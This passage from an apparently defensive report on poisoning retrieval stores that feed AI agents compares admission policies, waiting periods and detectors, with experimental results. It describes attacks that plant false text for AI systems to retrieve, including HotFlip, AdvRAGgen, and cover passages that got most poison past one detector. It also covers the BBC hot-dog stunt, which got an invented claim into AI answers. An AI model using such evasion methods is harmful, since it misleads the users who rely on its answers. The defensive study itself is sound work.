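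According to Zilliz's *Set Collection TTL*, the company's managed version of Milvus instead adds an expiry filter to every search, so expired entries disappear from results immediately. The service deletes them later, typically within 24 hours. An operator could probably build a deadline policy on this by setting each new entry to expire after one second and removing the expiry time when the checker approves the entry. If the search itself compares the expiry time with the clock, the policy needs no separate timer that could fall behind or crash. Zilliz offers expiry times for individual entries only as a public preview, and Xu and colleagues did not test them.

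### The bound on unvetted exposure

Hiding an item has no effect until searches respect the change. Xu and colleagues call this delay $\delta_{\text{hide}}$, and it includes the time the timer takes to act and the time the new mark takes to reach searches. If $T_p$ is the deadline, counted from first visibility, then

$$E_u \le T_p + \delta_{\text{hide}}$$

In one set-up, they measured a hide delay of about 0.43 seconds. With a deadline of 1 second, the bound is

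$$E_u \le 1 + 0.43 = 1.43\ \text{seconds}$$

The hide delay therefore lengthens the possible exposure by more than 40%. Exposure can last longer than 1.43 seconds, because the 0.43-second hide delay is the 95th percentile of 200 measurements, and about one hide in twenty took longer. If the timer crashes, provisional items stay searchable until someone restarts it.

The 0.43-second delay applies when the database stores the hidden mark and filters by it during the search. If a separate program keeps the marks and removes hidden items from the results after each search, hiding an item takes effect almost at once. Xu and colleagues used a separate program in their retrieval experiments, so the 0.43 seconds shouldn't be added to those results.

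The delay also depends on the database's consistency level, a setting that determines how up to date a search must be. Looser levels let a search ignore the latest changes, which can make it faster. Under the two looser levels, hidden items typically stayed in results for about 0.3 seconds. Under the two stricter ones, no completed search returned a hidden item, but each search could take about 0.42 seconds, so it's unclear from this test whether the change itself spread any faster.

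According to Zilliz's *Consistency Level*, its cloud service defaults to "Bounded Staleness", one of the looser settings. Zilliz's *ConsistencyLevel* says this setting tolerates results up to 5 seconds old by default. An operator who keeps the default and needs a firm limit should allow for those 5 seconds, since the 1-second deadline could then mean about 6 seconds of exposure.

The same bound applies to poisoning exposure only if the checker never approves a poisoned item. In the example at the start, the checker approved the fraudster's post after 38 seconds. With a 1-second deadline, searches would have returned the post for about a second, left it out for 37 seconds, and then returned it again until the afternoon.

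### What the newsgroup experiment found

Xu and colleagues tested the four policies on 600 posts from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of old online discussions. They took 75 posts from each of eight categories, including science, politics and religion, and removed headers and quoted replies. The queries were the opening words of other posts, and each search returned five results.

They then planted poisoned texts aimed at eight queries. Each text repeated its target query and added some confident filler. They did this in five separate workloads, each with its own queries and poison, while the checker had a backlog. To isolate the effect of timing, they used a perfect checker, which always gives the right verdict once it reaches an item. The table gives the median number of times that searches returned poison:

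| Policy | Poisoned retrievals | Range over the five workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Admit unchecked | 49 | 42–49 |
| Check first | 0 | 0 |
| Check later | 34 | 29–34 |
| Deadline of 1 second | 7 | 6–7 |

Each poisoned retrieval displaced about one honest result out of five. The deadline reduced the total harm only by ending the exposure sooner. When the checker kept up with new text, it reached the poison before the deadline, so there were three poisoned retrievals with or without the deadline.

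Xu and colleagues also varied the deadline:

| Deadline | Median poisoned retrievals |
|---|---|
| 0.15 seconds | 1 |
| 0.3 seconds | 3 |
| 1 second | 7 |
| 2 seconds | 14 |

The poison therefore turned up about seven times for each second it was visible, which explains the gap between 34 and 7. In matching runs on synthetic embeddings, the poison stayed visible for 4.7 seconds when the operator checked later, nearly five times as long as with a 1-second deadline. If the backlog had lasted a minute, the poison would still have turned up about 7 times with the deadline, but about 400 times with checking later. The fivefold reduction depends on the backlog length the researchers chose, and a real store could see a much larger benefit or none at all.

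The 49 retrievals under the unchecked policy are just as arbitrary, since the count would have kept rising if the test had run longer. The experiment does show that the timer worked as designed with real text and that searches returned the poison for as long as it was visible.

The poison also appeared in each workload for one to three of eight queries on the same topic that it was not written for, but for none of 40 queries on other topics. A post aimed at questions about remote access might therefore also appear for other questions about signing in, but probably not for questions about billing.

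A store of 600 posts is tiny, and planted text on a common subject would compete with more posts in a larger one. The researchers also ran an index of 100,000 embeddings on a single machine, and search speed was about the same under all four policies. But more than 98,000 of those embeddings were filler, and the test did not cover a store spread over many machines, where a hide has to reach every copy. The researchers also did not have a model write answers from the retrieved posts, so it is unknown how many of the seven poisoned retrievals, if any, would have led to wrong answers.

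### What honest text loses

Xu and colleagues' runs on synthetic embeddings used the same timing settings. When the checker was backlogged, an honest item took 6.3 seconds to become searchable if it was checked first, compared with at most 3 milliseconds under the deadline policy.

The deadline policy's advantage is smaller than it looks, because the honest items didn't stay visible. All six in each workload reached the deadline before the checker got to them, so they were hidden. Five of them came back before the end of the test, after a typical gap of 5.3 seconds, and one was still hidden when it ended. A typical honest item was therefore visible for about a second, disappeared, and returned about 6.3 seconds after it was admitted, which is when it would have first appeared if the operator had checked it first. The deadline policy made honest text available for one extra second, and it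 did the same for the poison.

When the checker kept up, checking first took only 0.62 seconds. The support agent answers 1,000 questions a day, or one every 86 seconds on average, so the chance of a question arriving during that delay is less than 1%. Even with the 6.3-second delay, the chance is about 7%, and most questions concern some other page. For a store like this one, checking first would rarely affect an answer, and the deadline policy would add complexity for little gain. The deadline policy makes more sense for a busy service that handles thousands of searches a second and has fast-changing text, such as outage reports.

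The deadline policy also works well only when checks usually finish before the deadline. If a person takes an hour to review each new post, a 1-second deadline shows the post for a second and then hides it until the review ends. A longer deadline would reduce these gaps but show unchecked content for longer. An operator can avoid this trade-off by adding enough checkers to finish in time under normal load. Xu and colleagues recommend checking content before showing it in any application that can't tolerate gaps.

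Gaps matter more when a new item replaces an old one. If the store removes the old "password only" page before the correction becomes hidden, the agent finds neither for several seconds. If the store keeps the old page until the checker approves the new one, the agent finds only the bad advice during the gap. Replacing the page in one step after the check avoids both problems, and software can quickly verify the company's own publishing system as a source.

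### When the checker is wrong

Xu and colleagues next tested a checker that mistakenly approved some poisoned items. With a 1-second deadline, median poisoned retrievals rose from 7 with a perfect checker to 9, 13 and 15 when the checker approved one, two and three poisoned items. These are still far fewer than the 49 without any checking, but the test ended within seconds, which makes the policy look better than it would over a longer period. An approved item stays in the store and keeps adding to the number of poisoned retrievals.

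They also built a real detector and measured how often it was right. It looks for repetition between the two halves of a text and measures how far the text is from its ten nearest neighbours in the store. They set its threshold on one group of texts and tested it on another:

| Type of text | Number tested | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison written with the known recipe | 128 | 125 | 3 |
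| Poison with a natural-looking cover text at the end | 64 | 4 | 60 |
| Honest text | 320 | 65 | 255 |

The detector caught 98% of the poison it was designed for but only 6% of a variant. An attacker who knows roughly how it works could get most texts past it by adding a cover passage. Other detectors may do better, but many published tests also rely on poison made by a familiar method. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) sorts 21 evaluations of defences by how the researchers made the poison, and several of those evaluations used PoisonedRAG's method.

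The detector refused 20% of honest texts, which may be the more serious problem in daily use. Suppose 1% of new items are poisoned, a rate within the range that Xu and colleagues assume for attackers. Out of 10,000 new items, the detector would refuse about 2,000 honest ones and at most about 98 poisoned ones, so more than 95% of its refusals would be mistakes. A company that ran its forum search this way would need someone to review the refusals, and each review would take far longer than a second.

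Finally, the researchers replayed the detector's decisions under each policy, with 300 new items in each run. The detector wrongly approved 38 poisoned items and wrongly refused 29 honest ones. All 38 poisoned items were still searchable at the end, whether the operator checked first, checked later or used a deadline. The refused honest items never appeared if the operator checked first, and appeared only briefly under the other two policies. The admission policy therefore made almost no difference to which of these items stayed searchable.

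### Why hidden items can leave a search short of results

Hidden items stay in the index, so the software has to filter them out of each search's results. *VADER* (2026) distinguishes filtering during the search from filtering afterwards. Filtering afterwards removes ineligible matches from the finished list, so the agent may receive fewer results than it asked for. In an example from Alibaba Cloud, an index returns 40 candidates and a filter admits 10% of entries, which leaves four results on average. OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* gives a similar warning about restrictive filters.

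The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates than the agent needs. If the agent needs *k* results and the software fetches α times as many, the search comes up short when the hidden share of the candidates is greater than

$$1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If the agent needs five results and the software fetches ten, the search still works as long as no more than five are hidden. If the software fetches 20, up to 15 can be hidden.

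The hidden share of the whole store is a poor guide to whether this will happen, because hidden items may cluster around one subject. Xu and colleagues hid 30% of a store's items in three patterns. When the software fetched twice as many candidates as it needed, 0.7% of searches came up short if the hidden items were spread at random, and 8% if they clustered by subject. The figure rose to 26% when the researchers chose the hidden items to match the test queries, as a worst case. Fetching four times as many candidates prevented every shortage in these tests, though the researchers did not measure how it affected the speed of the index search or the computing resources it used.

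An attacker could try to cause something like that worst case. If the fraudster submits hundreds of posts about remote access and the timer hides them all, the agent sees none of them, but they can still fill the list of candidates and crowd out the manual page. The agent would then get too few results about remote access, or none. Deleting hidden items soon after the checker rejects them would limit this.

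Software can also keep searching until it has enough results. *SIEVE* (2025), unrelated to the Boolean search system of the same name, describes a method that first estimates how many candidates it needs from the share of entries that qualify, then doubles the number if too few remain. pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* describes a similar option in pgvector, an extension for the PostgreSQL database. This option scans more of the index until it has enough results or reaches a set limit. A flood of hidden posts would slow such searches, and if a search reached its limit first, the agent would still get too few results.

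Filtering during the search avoids the shortage. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, it returned the correct full list whenever enough visible items existed. But the hidden mark has to reach the index first, which caused the delay of about 0.43 seconds. Operators can filter during the search if they can accept a short delay, or filter afterwards and fetch extra candidates if they need hides to take effect immediately.

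Neither kind of filter is enough in a store that turns documents into a graph of linked facts. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* found that descriptions extracted from an unapproved document still reached the model after the software filtered out that document's chunks. Such a store has to check a document before indexing it, or give every description the same hidden mark as the document it came from.

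## How long to hold new content back

Xu and colleagues tested deadlines of about a second, which is long enough for software to score a text but not for a person to read it. An operator can also impose a waiting period of hours or days before a new item becomes searchable. The delay helps only if someone is likely to expose planted text in the meantime, and it does harm when it holds back a genuine correction.

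### From a blog post to an answer within a day

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how quickly an invented claim could reach AI answers by publishing a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place. The trick takes about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating his ranking as fact within 24 hours, Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Google warns site owners that crawling can be slow, but that delay is therefore not a reliable protection.

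Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, and journalists differ on why. Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) reports that Claude flagged the page as a possible joke. Gizmodo says Claude may only have been slower to pick up the page. Recognizing a joke offers some protection, but a slow index only postpones the false answer. A single page on a silly subject is not enough evidence to tell which company's tools are safer.

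Germain had chosen an easy subject. Gizmodo found no measurable search interest in it, and presumably nobody else had written about it, so his page had no honest competition in the search results and the models had nothing to compare it with. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several other pages were repeating his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false.

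Google and ChatGPT later corrected their hot-dog answers. But Germain had also made up a ranking of traffic police who hula-hoop, and when Scientific American's interviewer searched for it, Google's AI Overview described the officers as real.

Germain expects AI tools to do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, and worse on product recommendations, local businesses and news. But even a famous subject can have gaps in coverage. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026) describes how a hoax about politicians dying of rabies reached DuckDuckGo's AI answers in June. Many pages mention Donald Trump, but when such a hoax starts, hardly any deny that he has died of rabies. The WARP experiments also got invented businesses into reports on well-covered topics.

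Holding back the false rabies story for a few hours would have given news organizations time to deny it. A month's delay would probably have made no difference for Germain's page, because nobody was going to publish a correction to its false ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists.

*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used planted answers to pass himself off as an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

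### What Google's policy change does

On 15 May 2026, Google reworded the opening of its spam policies, which set out what can get a page demoted or removed from its search results. The earlier version defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares the two versions and shows that the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google says in its *Latest documentation updates* that it made the change to clarify that the policies cover all of Google Search.

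The new wording makes it harder for a marketing firm to argue that the rules ignore AI answers. It doesn't add a rule, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google maintains it was already enforcing the policies this way.

Google also still enforces its policy after publication. It finds violations through automated systems and, where needed, human review, but the policy sets no deadline for either and no waiting period for new pages. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from results, which would hurt an established business but not a fraudster who can quickly open another site.

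Developing automated detection for a banned practice can take a long time. PPC Land reports that Google announced a policy in March 2024 against publishing third-party pages on a respected site to benefit from its ranking. Google began enforcing the policy by hand that May and was still developing automated detection in 2025. In May 2025, a year before the new wording, PPC Land had also described companies getting into AI Overviews by ranking themselves "best".

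Google told the BBC that its filters keep 99% of results free of spam, according to Infobae. Even if that is right, an average over all searches is weak evidence about the results for a question that only one page answers. The policy also doesn't protect an operator who collects web pages without using Google's results.

### How quickly Wikipedia's editors undo bad edits

Wikipedia is a good place to measure how quickly people catch manipulation because it publishes the time of every edit and reversal. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and other security researchers, used these records to study attacks on text that developers collect for training models.

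At the time of the study, Wikipedia published a complete copy of its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month. Software copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and edit the article just beforehand. Even if volunteers soon undid the edit, the published copy would keep it. The researchers, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, but they expected bans and limits on the rate of editing to keep the real figure lower.

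A retrieval store that fetches an article once a week may copy a version that is one minute old and keep it until the next fetch. A long crawl interval is therefore no substitute for a waiting period, and it makes a bad copy last longer.

To measure how quickly editors react, Carlini and colleagues took 18 months of edits, from January 2021 to June 2022, and identified reversals by phrases that editors commonly use in their comments. They counted the time from the edit just before each reversal:

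| Time since the edit | Share of reversals made by then |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% |
| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

Editors undo half of these edits almost immediately, then slow down sharply, and only about 3% of reversals happen between 30 minutes and an hour. The figures cover only edits that somebody eventually reversed, so they leave out false claims that nobody caught. They also somewhat understate how long editors take, because the bad edit may have been an earlier one.

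The researchers also give an average reversal time of 2.5 hours, which is too low to fit the percentages. If a tenth of reversals take more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and the 22% that take between an hour and a day add at least another 0.2, for a total of at least 2.6. The percentages are more useful than the average for choosing how long to hold content back.

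One defence the researchers propose is to hold the copy for a day, apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time, and then release it. This would let through 10% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a 5-minute hold. A retrieval store could do much the same by fetching an article, waiting, and checking its edit history before making the new text searchable. This would work less well for rarely visited articles and for languages with few moderators, where bad edits tend to last longer.

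English Wikipedia protects a small share of its articles with a system called pending changes, which hides edits by new or unregistered users from ordinary readers until an experienced editor accepts them. An operator whose software fetches the latest version of an article, rather than the latest accepted one, could lose this protection.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sells a live feed of edits through its Wikimedia Enterprise service. The feed includes signals such as an estimate of how likely editors are to revert an edit and information about the person who made it. An operator could use these to admit low-risk edits at once and hold the others back. An attacker might get around this by first building up a record of harmless edits.

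### Waiting periods for software packages

Programmers already use waiting periods, which they call cooldowns, against a similar threat. They install packages of ready-made code from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Many projects install new versions automatically, so an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version and reach thousands of projects before anyone notices. With a cooldown, the installer ignores a version until it has been public for a set time.

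In *package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) reports the engineer William Woodruff's finding that eight of ten such attacks were stopped in less than a week. A seven-day wait would have avoided about eight of the ten. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 44% to 97%, and even that assumes the ten were a random sample. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) also recommends a week, on the grounds that registries remove most malicious versions within hours or days. Semgrep sells security software, but following this advice doesn't require buying any.

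Two attacks in March 2026 fit this pattern. An attacker hijacked a maintainer's account for axios, one of npm's most widely used packages, and published malicious versions on both of its release branches within 39 minutes. Malicious releases of the LiteLLM package appeared on PyPI. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that both sets of releases were removed within hours and that a waiting period would probably have kept them out.

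He treats a third attack from that month, on the security tool Trivy, as a different kind of case. The attackers used a force-push, a command that overwrites code already published. If a waiting period counts from when a version first appeared, the replacement code can look old enough to install. A retrieval store has the same weakness if it goes by the age of a page instead of the age of its current text. The operator can avoid this by restarting the wait whenever the hash of the text changes, but an attacker could then delay a correction indefinitely by making trivial edits to the page.

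Studies of past attacks probably overstate the benefit of waiting, because they can include only discovered attacks. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), for example, reconstructs 12 incidents involving 41 malicious releases, and includes only those where an official warning or later investigation identified the malicious versions. Some known attacks also last far longer than a week. The 21 incidents daniakash reviews in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* include the SolarWinds breach, in which malicious updates circulated for months in 2020 before investigators found them.

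Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting relies on someone else finding the problem first. If everyone waited a week and nobody looked, the same attacks would succeed a week later. For packages, relying on others is reasonable because security companies scan new releases whether or not customers have installed them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) says the wait gives detection tools and community reports time to work. But Datadog, another security company, points out that scanners catch only what they have rules for. Willison (2026), writing after another successful attack, guesses that waiting a few days is currently the best defence. He notes that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, now waits after a new release.

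The parallel with retrieval stores is limited. A malicious package usually has to do something, such as collect passwords or contact a server, and a scanner can look for code that does this. The fraudster's phone number does nothing until a customer rings it. Package registries also have a central place to report and remove a bad release, while a company may never learn that a forum moderator has deleted a post.

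### A simple model of the best wait

How long to hold new content back depends on the harm caused by delay, the risk of poisoning and the speed of detection. The simple model below uses hypothetical numbers to show how these factors combine.

Let *c* be the cost of delaying a new item by an hour, *p* the probability that the item is poisoned, and *H* the total harm it does if it becomes searchable. While the operator holds the item, people or software detect poison at a constant rate of μ per hour, so the average time to detection is 1/μ hours. The chance that a poisoned item is still undetected after *T* hours is $e^{-\mu T}$. The expected cost of a wait of *T* hours is then

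$$C(T)=cT+pH\,e^{-\mu T}$$

The first term grows with the wait and the second shrinks. Their sum is lowest where one more moment of waiting costs as much as it saves:

$$\frac{dC}{dT}=c-\mu pH\,e^{-\mu T}=0$$

Solving for *T* gives the best wait:

$$T^{*}=\frac{\ln(pH\mu/c)}{\mu}$$

Waiting initially prevents harm at a rate of *pHμ* per hour. If this rate is no more than *c*, the best wait is zero.

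Suppose one item in 1,000 is poisoned, a poisoned item does 10,000 units of harm, each hour's delay does 1 unit, and detection takes 2 hours on average (μ = 0.5). Admitting every item immediately causes an expected 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units of harm per item. The best wait is ln(5)/0.5, or about 3.2 hours, which reduces the expected harm to about 5.2 units: 3.2 from delay and 2 from the one in five poisoned items still undetected by then.

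The assumed share of poison is plausible for a public collection. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) reports 17 cases of vandalism in a random sample of 10,000 edits by people to Wikipedia's companion database, or 0.17%. Vandalism is cruder than poisoning, and a store that attracts fraudsters could have a much higher share, but the best wait grows only with the logarithm of *p* and *H*. Ten times the harm would raise it only from 3.2 hours to 7.8.

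The speed of detection matters more. With the other values unchanged, the model gives:

| Average time to detection | Best wait | Poison still admitted | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | none | 100% | 10.0 |
| 5 hours | 3.5 hours | 50% | 8.5 |
| 2 hours | 3.2 hours | 20% | 5.2 |
| 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 5% | 2.0 |
| 5 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.8% | 0.5 |

Past a certain point, holding new content back longer does more harm than it prevents, so a very long wait is a poor way to make up for slow checks. Faster detection shortens the wait and lets less poison through, so an operator choosing between a longer wait and another moderator should usually choose the moderator.

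### Where the assumptions fail

Detection rarely happens at a constant rate. Wikipedia's reversal figures imply a rate of about 8.3 per hour in the first five minutes, but only about 0.05 per hour between the first hour and the end of the first day. Obvious vandalism is removed quickly, and what remains is harder to spot or on pages that few people read.

This changes the best wait considerably. If people caught poison as quickly as Wikipedia's editors reverse edits, and losses were as in the main example, the best of four waits would be 30 minutes, with an expected loss of 4.0 units, compared with 5.1 for 5 minutes, 4.2 for 1 hour and 25 for 1 day. An operator who put the published average of 2.5 hours into the formula would wait 3.5 hours. If delay were a hundredth as harmful, 1 day would be the best of the four.

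The model also assumes that somebody would eventually detect every poisoned item. If half of the poisoned items would go unrecognized however long the operator waited, the best wait in the main example falls to 1.8 hours and lowers the expected cost only from 10 to 8.8. If four-fifths would go unrecognized, no wait lowers the expected cost. That is a realistic worry, since a cover passage got most poison past the detector that Xu and colleagues built.

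Holding an item back can slow detection if staff learn of bad posts mainly from customers' complaints about the agent's answers, because a post that the agent can't yet retrieve won't prompt any. μ must therefore describe detection during the wait. Forum readers and moderators can still see a held post, but the agent's own notes have no such readers, so holding them back does little unless someone reviews them.

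A patient attacker can also plan for the delay. The fraudster loses little if his post becomes searchable on Friday instead of Monday, as long as nobody removes it and his phone number still works. Delay hurts an attacker more if the attack depends on being first. For example, if he posts a false explanation of an error message that first appeared this morning, the company may have published the real one by the afternoon.

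Honest errors can also get through, however long the wait. Datadog points out that an accidental security flaw in a long-published package passes every age limit. A forum user's well-meant but outdated advice would too.

### The manual, the forum and a security advisory

A single waiting period for the whole store would be a mistake, because the support agent's sources differ in all four quantities. The values here are invented, and one unit is the cost of delaying an ordinary manual correction by an hour:

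| New item | *p* | *H* | μ per hour | *c* per hour | Best wait | Expected cost, no wait | Expected cost, best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual correction | 0.00001 | 50,000 | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 hours | 20 | 4 |
| Security advisory, ordinary review | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 500 | none | 100 | 100 |
| Security advisory, call to the issuer | 0.001 | 100,000 | 20 | 500 | 4 minutes | 100 | 60 |

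Few people can write to the manual, so poison there is rare. Customers would trust a poisoned entry, so *H* is large, but waiting would prevent at most 0.25 units of harm an hour while causing 1. The case for publishing at once is even stronger for the correction to "password only", because delaying it is dangerous.

Anyone can post on the forum, and a delay seldom matters because one more post rarely decides an answer. The model gives a wait of about 30 hours, after which about 5% of the poison would still get through. The store's software must fetch the post again after the wait and drop it if a moderator has removed it, or the wait achieves nothing. On a deserted forum, μ is close to zero and the formula gives no wait, because waiting wouldn't help. The posts could still be poisoned, so the operator has to check them some other way or leave them out.

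It is harder to decide how long to hold back a security advisory. Suppose a public feed announces that intruders are exploiting a flaw in the file-sharing program and tells customers to change a setting immediately. If the notice is genuine, each hour of delay leaves customers exposed to intruders. If it's fake, customers who follow it may open their systems to an attacker. With ordinary review, the best choice under the model is to admit the notice at once, but the expected loss is 100 units. If an employee can call the issuer on a known number and get an answer in three minutes on average, waiting about four minutes reduces the expected loss to 60.

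Attackers will imitate whatever gets through fastest. If the store exempts any text that looks like a security advisory from the hold, they will write their next posts to look like advisories. The exemption has to depend on the text's source in the store's own records, not on how urgent the text sounds.

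## Checks on new content and what they miss

An operator who lets the software company's own advisories skip the waiting period relies on a check of the source. Checks can also examine how a text is written, where its embedding lies relative to others in the store, and whether other documents agree with it. A check that needs only the text and the store can run once, before the text is added. A check that needs the customer's question has to run during each search, which slows answers but doesn't delay new text.

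| What the check examines | Typical method | When it can run | Planted text that passes | Honest text at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Verify a digital signature | Before admission | Text from a stolen or misused account | Unsigned posts by the public |
| Wording | Reject text that is garbled, repetitive or addressed to an AI | Before admission | A fluent false claim | Error logs, code, clumsy posts |
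| Position among embeddings | Reject text that lies far from its neighbours | Before admission | An ordinary page with one number changed | The first report on a new subject |
| Agreement | Compare its claims with other documents | Before admission for simple facts, otherwise during a search | Several planted texts that agree | A lone correction |

The problems in the last column are serious for a store that updates quickly. A true report of a new event is often unlike anything in the store, and no other document confirms it yet. Planted text often has both of these traits too.

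### Who supplied the text

A publisher can sign a document with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have. Software with the matching public key can then confirm that someone with the private key signed the text and that it has not changed since. *Beyond the Document* (2026) lists several standards for such records, including C2PA content credentials, which attach signed statements to a file, and in-toto and SLSA, which record how developers built a piece of software. A valid signature is evidence of who vouched for a text, but the text may still be false.

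*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for government agencies whose agents answer questions about taxes and benefits. The system refuses any document without a valid signature. That rule would keep out the fraudster's forum post, but also every honest one, because ordinary users don't sign what they write. It is better suited to a manual or an official feed.

Signatures don't stop an insider. Suppose a tax-office employee changes the standard deduction (the income a person can earn tax-free) from $15,000 to $15,500 and signs the altered document with a valid key. The software confirms the signature and admits the document. In Patil's notation, where *A* is the insider and $D_{\text{prov}}$ is a defence that checks only signatures,

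$$\mathrm{ASR}(A, D_{\text{prov}}) = \mathrm{ASR}(A, \text{no defence})$$

Patil proves this rather than measuring it. The proof is that the defence admits everything the insider signs. An outsider who steals the key can also sign content that the defence will admit.

### How the text is written

Some attacks leave traces in the wording. HotFlip's word substitutions, for example, often produce gibberish, which has high perplexity, so a filter can reject text above some limit. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured perplexity for several kinds of poison on two collections. These figures are for attacks tuned to an embedding model called Contriever:

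| Text | Natural Questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 143 | 143 |
| HotFlip, words in one place | 989 | 274 |
| HotFlip, words spread through the text | 1,827 | 631 |
| Query pasted into the text | 119 | 100 |
| AdvRAGgen | 74 | 53 |

A perplexity limit low enough to stop the last two attacks would also reject the typical clean document. Even HotFlip sometimes scored below clean text. When the researchers tuned it to a different embedding model, its perplexity was 113 on Natural Questions and 86 on the financial questions.

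AdvRAGgen is designed to be hard to detect. It uses a language model trained to paraphrase a misleading document, with rewards for keeping the meaning, matching the target query's embedding and sharing few word sequences with the query. The last reward helps the text get past a check for pasted-in queries. An operator could instead reject unusually fluent text, but would probably reject professionally edited manuals too.

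The researchers also tried rewriting documents with a large language model before indexing them. This broke up HotFlip's word lists but did little against the two readable attacks, because a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is still false and on topic. Filters for instruction-like wording don't stop such claims either.

### Where the text lies among the embeddings

A small edit can change a fact completely while barely changing the text's embedding. Patil changed a $22,500 tax deduction to $72,500, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. He tested 174 such pairs with two embedding models. A check that flagged any change in similarity above 0.05 caught none of them. When the limit was lowered to 0.02, the check caught one pair with one model and three with the other.

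Patil explains this with a bound. Many embedding models average the numbers they compute for each token. If a passage *d* has *n* tokens and an attacker changes *t* of them to produce *d′*, the embedding η moves by at most

$$\lVert \eta(d') - \eta(d) \rVert \le \frac{t}{n}\,B$$

where *B* is the most that any one token's numbers can change. The size of the false amount doesn't appear in the formula. The proof assumes that changing one token leaves the numbers for the others alone, which isn't true of modern embedding models, because they compute each token's numbers from the whole passage. The measurements don't depend on that assumption, though. An insider who changed a few digits of the support number on the company's contact page would probably escape an embedding check in the same way.

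Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences against a different attack, in which someone adds text to an irrelevant document so that searches return it. One of them, RAGPart, splits each document into *N* fragments, embeds each fragment, and averages the embeddings within every combination of *k* fragments. With five fragments and combinations of three, each document gets ten averaged embeddings, each stored in a separate index. The software searches all ten indexes and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. It can compute the embeddings before admitting a document, but it can count appearances only after a query arrives.

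If the attacker's text fills only a few fragments, averaging dilutes it. The researchers assume that a combination is harmless if it contains no more than one poisoned fragment. With $n_p$ poisoned fragments, the vote then keeps the document out if

$$\sum_{j\ge 2}\binom{n_p}{j}\binom{N-n_p}{k-j}<\frac{1}{2}\binom{N}{k}$$

Here *j* is the number of poisoned fragments in a combination, so the left side counts the combinations with two or more. If two of the five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten combinations meet that condition, and the defence holds. If three are poisoned, seven do, and the defence fails. The fraudster's whole post is about remote access, so all five fragments would match the customer's question.

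RAGMask works entirely at query time. It retrieves more documents than the agent needs, hides one short stretch of a document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. It removes any stretch whose hiding lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, then ranks the documents again. This catches a query pasted into a document, but it could also remove the one sentence in a long manual page that answers the question, since hiding that sentence also lowers the similarity.

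The researchers tested both defences on 512 questions, with four embedding models and four attacks. They counted an attack as successful if a search returned at least one poisoned document, whether or not it would have affected a model's answer. Both defences made all four attacks less successful. RAGPart reduced their success slightly more, while RAGMask harmed search quality less in a clean collection.

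RAGPart's ten indexes need about ten times the storage and comparisons of a single index. RAGMask instead runs the embedding model many more times per query. If it retrieves 20 documents of 500 tokens each and hides ten tokens at a time, each query takes 1,000 extra runs.

Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a document that says "The capital of France is Berlin". Such a document is similar to a question about France's capital because both are about the same subject. To find the error, software has to compare the claim with other information.

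### Whether other documents agree

Patil's system checks amounts and percentages against a registry of figures from other documents. It finds each figure by its format, uses the surrounding text to identify what the figure refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single person, and looks up the same item in the registry. If no other source agrees, the system flags the passage as suspicious, blocks it and gives the model a passage with the accepted figure instead. The check can run before a passage enters the store or during a search.

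Patil tested the system on 2,742 passages from five publications of the IRS, the US tax agency. He made 430 false passages by changing real figures. The system caught all of them, while an embedding check missed 81.6%. The system took about 7 milliseconds per document and 8 per query.

The perfect score depends on how Patil chose the figures. Of the 199 in the registry, he altered only the 86 that appear in at least two places. For the other 113, the software would have had no second source to compare with. When he deliberately tried to evade the software, it caught 69.1% of the attacks. Figures written as "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars" or "$15.5K" got past because the software didn't recognize them as amounts. His test for false alarms used 100 Wikipedia passages with no government figures, so it doesn't show how often the software would block a genuine correction.

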